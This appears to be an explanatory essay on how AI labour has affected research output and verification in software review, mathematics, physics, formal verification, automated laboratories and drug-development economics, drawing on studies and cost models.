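*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Comparing developers with colleagues in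 the same month gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times for the part due to AI. Other methods gave smaller estimates, and the company, which set no limit on tool use, was an unusually favourable setting for AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a difference that could also reflect the newer programming languages. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

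Reviewing became the bottleneck, as Jones's model would predict. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company then changed its method, roughly as Davidson predicts. The share of pull requests that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

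The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the new method may have removed the bottleneck with little loss of quality. But developers could undo only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and fewer people were now reading the code.

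## What AI research labour has delivered in theory, software and the laboratory

A computer can check every step of a proof, so mathematicians can rule out mistakes more reliably than programmers who review one another's code. Under Jones's model, cheap AI labour should also have its largest effect in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and its smallest in the laboratory. The results up to December 2026 fit that order.

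### Mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

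One of the manuscripts, which runs to 199 pages, proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude them from any strip of fixed width. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of the result as "complete science fiction". Another manuscript settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

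The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The zeta result was an exception and presumably cost far more. If each of the 4,000 problems cost the same, including the failures, the total comes to about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with some progress and about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Even the highest of these figures is perhaps two months of a mathematician's pay.

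Giving each agent its own problem also avoids the duplication that holds back large teams. Output should grow in proportion to the number of agents, at least until good problems run out. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so the success rate probably depends heavily on who picks the problems and how.

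Still, some of the manuscripts depended on others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the same release, and four other manuscripts cite the zeta result. Such dependence lets a field advance quickly, but it also spreads mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which is normal for work at the edge of mathematics.

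These advances extend well beyond OpenAI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The resolved problems now include the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on November 20, working with internal Claude models.

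The models do more than search for counterexamples, which are often easier to check than to find. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. In djbinder's figures for the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Famous problems are easy to count, but counting the ones AI has solved may overstate its contribution to mathematics, because someone had already stated each problem precisely and persuaded others that it mattered. Mathematicians also spend time deciding which questions to ask and inventing the concepts needed to ask them, and the count leaves out that work.

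### Credit for old answers

AI companies have overstated their mathematical results before. In 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the answers were already in print. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) adds that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, 14 of which turned out to be in earlier papers.

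Finding a forgotten proof is useful research labour, and copies of a model probably do it very well. It does not show that the model can produce a new proof. The difference may matter little for budgeting, since a group that needs the theorem gets it either way, but a forecast of future discoveries should count only new proofs.

In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten major mathematics problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The $2,000 excludes the time of the people who then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The same month, some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the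 paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said that a company doing high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

When people and models work together, it can be impossible to say who did what. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one solution because one author said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Cases like this make it harder to estimate how many mathematicians a model replaces, because the answer may be none even though the model made the result possible.

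### What a computer check leaves open

About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete, machine-checkable proof in Lean. In November, the Xena Project, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reported that about 45% of the papers had checkable proof code. Experts have to read the remaining results themselves or accept them on trust.

Reading proofs is slow. For First Proof, a test of AI on ten mathematical problems, 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard University to grade the answers of four AI systems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that the four systems together got passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Grading the problems in OpenAI's release at the same ratio would take more than a thousand mathematicians, and nobody could assemble that many.

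A Lean check removes most of this work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the paper claims to prove. According to Novaknown, the two did not match in about 38 of 290 (13%) of OpenAI's checked files, an error that no proof checker can catch. For a famous problem, confirming the match can be quick. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's public library, so a specialist could confirm it in minutes. A statement that needs many new definitions takes longer, because any of them could be wrong.

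Models have also made writing formal proofs much faster. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and other mathematicians took months to verify its 129 pages. Buzzard began a project to translate it into Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years. In 2026 Claude completed the translation in 11 days, working largely on its own (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, although the formal version also has to prove many earlier results that Wiles could cite.

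Nobody will read all 13 million lines, and nobody needs to, because mathematicians already understood the proof. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. Six checking programs have confirmed it, but Novaknown reports that no person has read it or can explain why it works. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true and can safely use the many theorems that assume it. But they have not gained the new ideas that usually come with the proof of a great conjecture and help with other problems.

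The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the practical value lies in these ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of them, they could do all sorts of new things, some of them practical. He notes that people could instead leave AI models to understand and apply the ideas too. In a small example of how an idea can apply across fields, Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two of the October problems, which he said could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a distant field.

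So mathematics has its own bottleneck, human understanding, but it is a mild one. The field can keep accumulating theorems faster than mathematicians absorb them, and future models may well be able to build on theorems that no person has understood. The bottleneck is more serious for a company that wants to use a theorem in an engineering product, because its engineers have to know what the theorem means for the product.

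### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also need little besides thinking, but they have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day, which at $120 an hour could cost around $960, more than 300 times as much.

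Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions used as the answer key contained mistakes. That is impressive, and it also shows how hard this kind of work is to check.

Each question in the test was well defined, and somebody had already worked out an answer. A physicist with a new calculation has no such answer to compare it with. The usual checks are to see whether the result reduces to a known one in a simple case, or to repeat the calculation by another method. A copy of the model can do both for a few dollars more, but the other method has to be really different, or the copy may repeat the original mistake. Even a correct calculation shows only what a theory implies. Experiments have to test whether the theory describes the world, and equipment such as particle accelerators has not fallen in price as fast as AI has.

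### Proofs about software

A mathematical proof can also show that a program will never fail in a particular way. Such formal verification used to take so much work that engineers reserved it for a few critical systems. The best known, a small operating-system core called seL4, took about 20 person-years to verify.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs cover 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They guarantee that each program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running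 Linux, so it does not cover faults in a real chip.

The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that a program doesn't crash. A library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass a check for crashes, so multiplying 123 libraries by 20 person-years would not give the labour saved.

With the weaker claim, nobody had to write 123 specifications by hand, because programmers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries. A fuzz test runs software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. The researchers automatically converted each test into a formal statement that no input would crash the software, and Claude then had to prove it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines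 of proof for the checking program Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

Trying to prove that a program is safe also reveals its bugs. Claude found and fixed hundreds that years of fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, where certain inputs could overflow the memory set aside for them. In a few cases, the project went beyond ruling out crashes. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard.

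Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They were writing for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services and so has an interest in the work remaining hard. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to write a formal description of one of the company's own programs and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real. But a model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the same mistake about the program in both, and the check will still succeed.

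Ordinary bug-hunting has no proof checker, and human work soon became the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) reports that finding vulnerabilities is now easy to divide among many copies of a model, while confirming, ranking and fixing them are the slow steps. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview searched open-source projects and reported 23,019 vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. When Anthropic released these figures, security experts, most of them from six outside firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

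Those rates are good, but about 4,450 serious reports were still waiting for an expert. Nearly four in ten of these would probably turn out to be false or less urgent.

### The experimental loop

Laboratory research is a loop. A scientist forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment to test it, measures what happens, and revises the hypothesis. The first and last steps are mostly thinking. The steps in between need materials, equipment and manual work, and they take as long as cells take to grow or chemicals to react.

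Four well-known systems use AI for different parts of this loop. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results and plans the next round. Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, analyses existing data. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, leaving fewer steps to people than the other three systems did.

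| System | Hypothesis | Experiment | Analysis | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | AI, with experts choosing from its list | People | People | Mostly people |
| Robin | AI | People | AI | AI |
| Kosmos | AI | None, uses existing data | AI | AI |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AI | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials | AI | AI |

### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, then some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system compares the hypotheses in pairs and ranks them by how often they win, using a rating system like the one in chess. Other agents combine and improve the leading hypotheses. With more computing time, the system can run more rounds.

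The researchers tried the system on three biological problems. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts selected five existing drugs from its suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. Some of the five already had laboratory evidence behind them, which makes the success rate less surprising. The system also suggested KIRA6, an experimental compound that had no such evidence for this cancer, and it also inhibited leukaemia cells. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, but most never become treatments.

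The second problem was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University tested three drugs suggested by the system and two Peltz had picked himself on small lumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the AI's three choices reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. Human comparisons are rare, but five drugs is a very small sample. Chance alone would put both effective drugs among the AI's three 30% of the time. A specialist quoted by New Scientist in 2025 said that researchers already knew the drugs were antifibrotic.

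The third result attracted the most attention and the sharpest dispute. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but borrow tails from various viruses, and the tails let them enter different bacteria. Before the group published this, Penadés asked the co-scientist the same question, and two days later it ranked the right explanation first.

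New Scientist then reported that the group had published a key part of the answer in 2023, in a paper available to the system. The model still had to connect that finding with the question, which nobody outside the group seems to have done. The popular comparison of two days with a decade is also unfair because the group spent much of its time on experiments showing that the explanation was true, and the co-scientist did none of these. If Penadés had received its list at the start, he could have skipped some wrong turns, but he would still have had to test the suggestions in the laboratory.

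### Robin and Kosmos

Robin automates more of the research cycle. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and FutureHouse's scientists tested about ten of them on cultured cells. Robin analysed the data and found that one, Y-27632, had worked. It next proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on, interpreted the results and suggested a second batch of drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, worked better than Y-27632.

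The project took about two and a half months from first idea to finished paper. People did every experiment, and the paper credits Robin with the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis. The finding is modest. Ripasudil belongs to the same drug family as Y-27632, and eye researchers had been interested in that family for years. The cell tests confirmed only that ripasudil makes retinal cells take up more debris, which is far from showing that it prevents blindness.

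The AI system Kosmos starts with a dataset and a research goal, so it needs no laboratory. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours in which many agents search papers and analyse data in parallel. The agents share their findings through a structured record, which keeps the work coherent over some 200 agent sessions. In an average run, they read about 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code. Edison Scientific priced a run at about $200.

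Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did work that would have taken them about six months. The Kosmos paper reports seven findings. Three reproduced human researchers' results that Kosmos had not seen, and four were new. One new finding was statistical evidence that people with more of an enzyme called SOD2 have less scarring of the heart, a link previously seen in mice.

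Independent experts checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements about data analysis and 82% for those about the literature, but only 58% for those that interpreted the evidence as a whole, which is the work a scientist would most like to hand over. Kosmos also tended to pursue statistically significant patterns that were scientifically irrelevant.

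At $200, a run would not have to produce much to be worthwhile. If an expert on $120 an hour spent two full weeks checking a report, the checking would cost $9,600, nearly fifty times as much as the run but still far less than paying the expert for six months. But the data alone cannot establish whether SOD2 actually protects human hearts, which would need an experiment that changes the amount of the enzyme.

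### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo chose to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a process that robots can repeat cheaply thousands of times. It makes proteins using the contents of broken-open cells rather than living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, and researchers have long adjusted their proportions to get more protein for less money.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes six rounds of experiments that used 580 plates to test about 36,000 different mixtures for making a protein. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, a program checked that the robots could make them, and the laboratory ran them and returned the measurements. The cost of making a gram of the test protein fell 40%, from the previous record of $698 to $422. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved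 the laboratory protocol.

OpenAI demonstrated the improvement for one fluorescent protein that is easy to measure, and the recipe may not suit other proteins. The project is more convincing as a test of the loop than as a discovery. Each round gave GPT-5 thousands of clear numerical results showing how well its ideas had worked.

### A robot laboratory that misread its results

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows what can happen when nobody checks that middle step closely. It used robots and AI to make inorganic materials that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had tried some 350 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it had aimed for.

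Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. The lab identified its products by how they scattered X-rays, and its software often matched the patterns badly. The calculations also assumed that atoms of different elements occupy separate, orderly positions, but in real materials they often mix. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones with mixed atoms. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do.

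The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the results were misinterpreted. Because the software counted its own errors as successes, running the laboratory for longer would have produced more errors.

### How many experiments better choices save

If one in 50 drugs chosen at random has a desired effect on cells, and one in five chosen by an AI does, the AI saves 45 of every 50 tests. To confirm that saving, somebody also has to test drugs chosen at random, or at least drugs that a good scientist would have picked.

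Hardly any of these projects included such a comparison. Peltz's five drugs come closest, but they are too few to settle anything. OpenAI compared its final protein cost with an earlier record, so we don't know how well an ordinary statistical program would have done with the same robots and 36,000 tries. Twenty ingredients at five concentrations each would give about 95 trillion possible mixtures, far more than anyone could test. But scientists had never searched such spaces blindly, so the relevant reduction in testing is much smaller than 95 trillion divided by 36,000.

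Some evidence suggests that AI ideas look better before anyone tests them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models that came from either people or an AI. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the AI's ideas as more novel. After the researchers had spent around 100 hours on each project, the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores, and on several measures ended up lower. The study used AI models from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at judging what will work. The same test on biological ideas would take longer and cost much more, which is probably why nobody has done it on a large scale.

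Running fewer experiments may save little time. A laboratory can fit either five or 50 drugs on one plate and read them all on the same day, so choosing drugs better mainly saves materials. It saves weeks when it removes a whole round of design and testing, or when each test occupies an animal or a skilled person. Robin's choices mattered because people had to do the tests by hand. Ginkgo's robots made tests so cheap that GPT-5 could use thousands in every round. The remaining delay came from having to finish each round before designing the next.

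Even with better choices about what to test, a drug still has to be tried in patients. Robin needed two rounds of drug tests to arrive at ripasudil, and a better model might have needed one. Finding out whether the drug preserves sight would still take a trial of a year or more, because the disease damages the eye slowly.

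## Where the money and years go in making a new drug

Ripasudil was already a glaucoma drug, so researchers knew a good deal about its safety in people. A wholly new drug starts without that evidence. Most attempts to make one fail, and the successful ones usually take more than ten years. How much AI could save depends on which stages take the most money and time.

### From target to medicine

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. They test a large collection of molecules to find hits, which are molecules that affect the target. Chemists develop the best hits into leads, then make and test many variants of each lead until one is potent enough, reaches the right tissue and lasts long enough in the body. The company then tests this candidate for toxicity in animals, the last step before human trials.

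In Phase I, researchers check the drug's safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they look for the first evidence that it works, typically in a few hundred patients. In Phase III, they try to confirm the benefit in hundreds or thousands more. If Phase III succeeds, the company submits the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and his colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used industry benchmarks and Lilly's own data to estimate the cost, duration and success rate of each stage. Analysts still use their estimates as a baseline.

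| Stage | Cost per project | Years | Chance of success | Projects needed per approval | Spending per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hits | $1m | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | $24m |
| Turning hits into leads | $2.5m | 1.5 | 75% | 19.4 | $49m |
| Improving leads | $10m | 2 | 85% | 14.6 | $146m |
| Preclinical (animal) tests | $5m | 1 | 69% | 12.4 | $62m |
| Phase I | $15m | 1.5 | 54% | 8.6 | $128m |
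| Phase II | $40m | 2.5 | 34% | 4.6 | $185m |
| Phase III | $150m | 2.5 | 70% | 1.6 | $235m |
| Submission and review | $40m | 1.5 | 91% | 1.1 | $44m |
| Whole path | $263.5m | 13.5 | 4.1% | | $873m |

The number of projects needed for one approval comes from working backwards through the success rate at each stage. If 91% of submissions are approved, one approval takes 1/0.91, or 1.1, submissions. If 70% of drugs in phase III reach submission, those take 1.1/0.70, or 1.6, drugs in phase III, and so on back to about 24 projects at the start. The data company IQVIA uses much the same method to compare 14 large drug companies.

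Paul and colleagues' costs per project are fairly close to a separate estimate by Britain's Office of Health Economics, based on confidential company surveys from 2002 and 2003. Instrument Business Outlook's *Pharmaceuticals* gives the Office's figures for the five stages from animal tests to launch as $6.5 million, $16 million, $54 million, $129 million and $29 million. They add up to about $235 million, compared with Paul and colleagues' $250 million.

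### Failures and waiting

Taking a successful drug through every stage costs $263.5 million. Another $610 million or so, about 70% of the spending, goes on projects that fail. Phase II has the lowest success rate of any stage, and by the time a drug fails there, the company has already paid for all the earlier stages.

The $873 million also leaves out the cost of waiting. Investors could have earned a return elsewhere, which Paul and colleagues set at 11% a year. A dollar spent on finding hits is tied up for about 13 years before approval, so investors need about $3.90 back (1.11^13) to match that return. Applying the same calculation to every stage, assuming the money is spent, on average, halfway through each stage, raises the cost of an approval to $1,778 million, which economists call the capitalised cost. Slightly more than half of this is the cost of waiting. Nobody is billed for it,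 but investors take it into account when they choose what to fund.

Newer estimates of the total vary widely. According to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development put the capitalised cost at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars, while a study for the US health department put it at $879 million in 2018 dollars. The median for 63 drugs approved in the United States between 2009 and 2018 was $985 million, though the data came mainly from smaller companies and included many drugs for rare diseases. The consultancy Deloitte estimated $2,671 million for 2025. Vieira (2020) reviewed an earlier edition of Deloitte's estimate and found that Deloitte did not explain its method in detail.

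These studies cover different companies and diseases, so a threefold range is unsurprising. They differ less on what makes drugs expensive. In the health department's study, a successful drug costs $173 million by itself, $516 million including failures, and $879 million when the cost of waiting is added. The cost of waiting is 41% of that total and about 45% of the Tufts figure.

Success rates have probably got worse since 2010. Paul and colleagues' figures give a drug entering phase I an 11.7% chance of approval. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports 9.6% for 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015, with only 30.7% passing phase II. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives more recent rates of 52% for phase I, 28.9% for phase II and 8.1% overall. Putting these latest rates into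 the table, with its other numbers unchanged, raises spending per approval from $873 million to about $1,170 million and the capitalised cost to about $2.4 billion, which is close to the Tufts estimate.

### Three changes to the table

The table shows the effects of two hypothetical changes, separately and together. In the first, AI makes everything before human trials free and instant. In the second, it leaves that work as it is but raises the phase II success rate from 34% to 50%.

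| Change | Spending per approval | Capitalised cost | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $873m | $1,778m | 13.5 |
| Free, instant work before human trials | $592m (−32%) | $954m (−46%) | 8 |
| Phase II success of 50% | $683m (−22%) | $1,325m (−25%) | 13.5 |
| Both | $492m (−44%) | $764m (−57%) | 8 |

If early work were free, a company would save the $281 million spent on the first four stages. The saving in capitalised cost would be even larger, because capital costs build up longest on the earliest spending. If phase II success instead rose from 34% to 50%, a company would need only 68% as many projects at every stage up to and including phase II (0.34/0.50 = 0.68), while phase III and review would cost the same as before. The two savings overlap, because avoiding early work saves nothing once that work is free.

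On these figures, making early work free looks like a bigger gain than raising the phase II success rate, but it is also far less realistic. The early stages include making molecules, growing cells and dosing animals for months, and these would still take time even if thinking cost little. If AI made only the three discovery stages free and the animal tests stayed as they are, spending would fall by 25% and the path would still take nine years. The gap between the two changes also narrows with the more recent success rates, where free early work saves 35% and a phase II rate of 50% saves 31%.

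The estimate of eight years for the remaining stages may also be too low. Newer averages for US drugs are about 28 months for phase I, 34 for phase II, 38 for phase III and 16 for FDA review, which add up to 9.7 years.

Prediction could in principle save much more than the phase II example suggests. With a perfect test, a company could identify just before phase I which of its 8.6 candidates would eventually win approval. It would then pay $281 million for the early work and $245 million for one set of trials and one submission, 40% less in total than now. If the early work were also free, the company would still pay the $245 million. Going below that would require cheaper trials, because the successful drug would still have to be tested.

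Szalay, in a chapter for the OECD, says that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. In Paul and colleagues' table, the same change would cut actual spending by a third and the capitalised cost by 39%. The cut in actual spending is still larger than the saving from making early work free. Szalay adds that in the earliest phases, where each failure costs little, running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often.

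### Eroom's law

Early drug research has already become much cheaper over several decades. Yet the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, with "Eroom" being "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the R&D cost of each approved drug rises about a hundredfold in sixty years.

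*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists what improved over much of the same period. From the start of the 1980s to the end of the 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Working out a protein's structure by X-ray came to take a thousandth of the labour, and the cost of testing a molecule against a target fell to a tenth of its mid-1990s level. Yet drugs were more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s.

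Some of the rising cost has nothing to do with the science. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the Office of Health Economics found that development time rose from six years in the 1970s to 13.5 in the 2000s, partly because of more cautious regulators and a shift to complex, chronic diseases. New drugs also have to compete with old ones that work well and have become cheap. Scannell and Bosley object that the usual explanation for rising costs, that the easy discoveries came first, can easily become circular if the only evidence that a discovery was easy is that it was made cheaply.

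The decline seems to have stopped around 2012. Scannell and Bosley credit better laboratory models of rare diseases and of particular types of cancer, where a simple genetic fault makes the biology easier to reproduce. *The endless frontier?* also found that failure rates were lower for projects begun in 2010–2013 than in the previous decade, although the fall in phase III was not statistically significant. AI would therefore not have to break Eroom's law, but the earlier decline is still the best historical evidence that making molecules and data far cheaper need not make medicines cheaper.

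### Why a better test beats more candidates

Scannell and Bosley argue that the missing factor was predictive validity, which is how well a test's ranking of drug candidates matches how they would rank in people. They measure it as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

In their model, every candidate has a test score Y and a true value in patients R, which are correlated and both follow a normal distribution. The company keeps candidates that score above some threshold y, and a candidate is good if its true value is above r. The share of kept candidates that are good is

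P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

A company that can test more candidates can set a higher threshold. The table shows the calculation for a collection in which one candidate in a hundred is good.

| Correlation between test and patients | Good candidates when the company keeps the top 1 in 1,000 | Good candidates when it keeps the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
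| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share from 14% to 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead, with no extra candidates, increases the share slightly more. With a very poor test, extra candidates add almost nothing, because the company is mostly selecting molecules that happen to score well on the test. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 improvement in correlation, which most researchers would regard as noise, can make up for a tenfold and sometimes a hundredfold difference in the number of candidates.

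Adding more tests does not easily make up for the lack of a good one. In another of their examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 outperforms three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6, and needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds, compared with 70. Adding a test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the existing test but predicts patients' results poorly.

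From this they propose an explanation for Eroom's law. When a disease has a good laboratory model, researchers use it to find good drugs and then stop working on that disease, which leaves the diseases with poor models. They call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to check because hardly anyone measures predictive validity. It does fit the history of drug research around the middle of the last century, when researchers tried few drugs and understood little about how they worked, but often tested them early in people, which is the most valid test available.

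### What this means for AI labour

If a million copies of a model design molecules and a laboratory test picks the winners, the copies add candidates but don't change the correlation between the test's results and the drugs' effects in patients. Each candidate that enters phase I costs an average of $69 million in trials and review, so testing ten times as many candidates of the same quality would cost ten times as much. Better molecules help with some problems, such as a drug that breaks down too quickly in the body, but they can't make a project succeed if its target has little to do with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that, in early results, AI-designed drugs pass phase I unusually often but phase II at about the ordinary rate, which is consistent with this.

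Choosing better targets looks more promising. The consultancy Capgemini reports that drugs whose targets have strong support from human genetics are more than twice as likely to get from phase I to approval. If a twofold gain came entirely in phase II, spending per approval would fall by 34%, slightly more than if early work were free and instant. AI copies can also read everything known about a gene cheaply and in parallel, although many common diseases do not have a simple genetic cause.

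A cost model in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* gives an idea of the value of understanding the biology. In the model, a complex vaccine and an "unprecedented" one cost the same at each stage and take equally long to develop. The complex vaccine has a 22% chance of passing phase II and a 64% chance of passing phase III, compared with 5% and 40% for the unprecedented one. Including the cost of candidates that fail, one successful vaccine costs about $1.1 billion if it is complex and $5.6 billion if it is unprecedented.

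AI could also help to build better tests. The Liver-Chip, a recent attempt at a better test, is a small device lined with human liver cells that is meant to show whether a drug will damage the liver. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) tested 870 chips on 27 drugs with known effects in people. The chips caught 87% of the toxic drugs and raised no false alarms. Ewart and colleagues added predictive validity to Paul and colleagues' cost model and estimated that wide use of the chip would be worth over $3 billion a year to the industry. Several members of Ewart's team work for Emulate, which makes the chip, and 27 drugs is a small sample. The chip also can't show whether a drug works, which is the main purpose of phase II trials.

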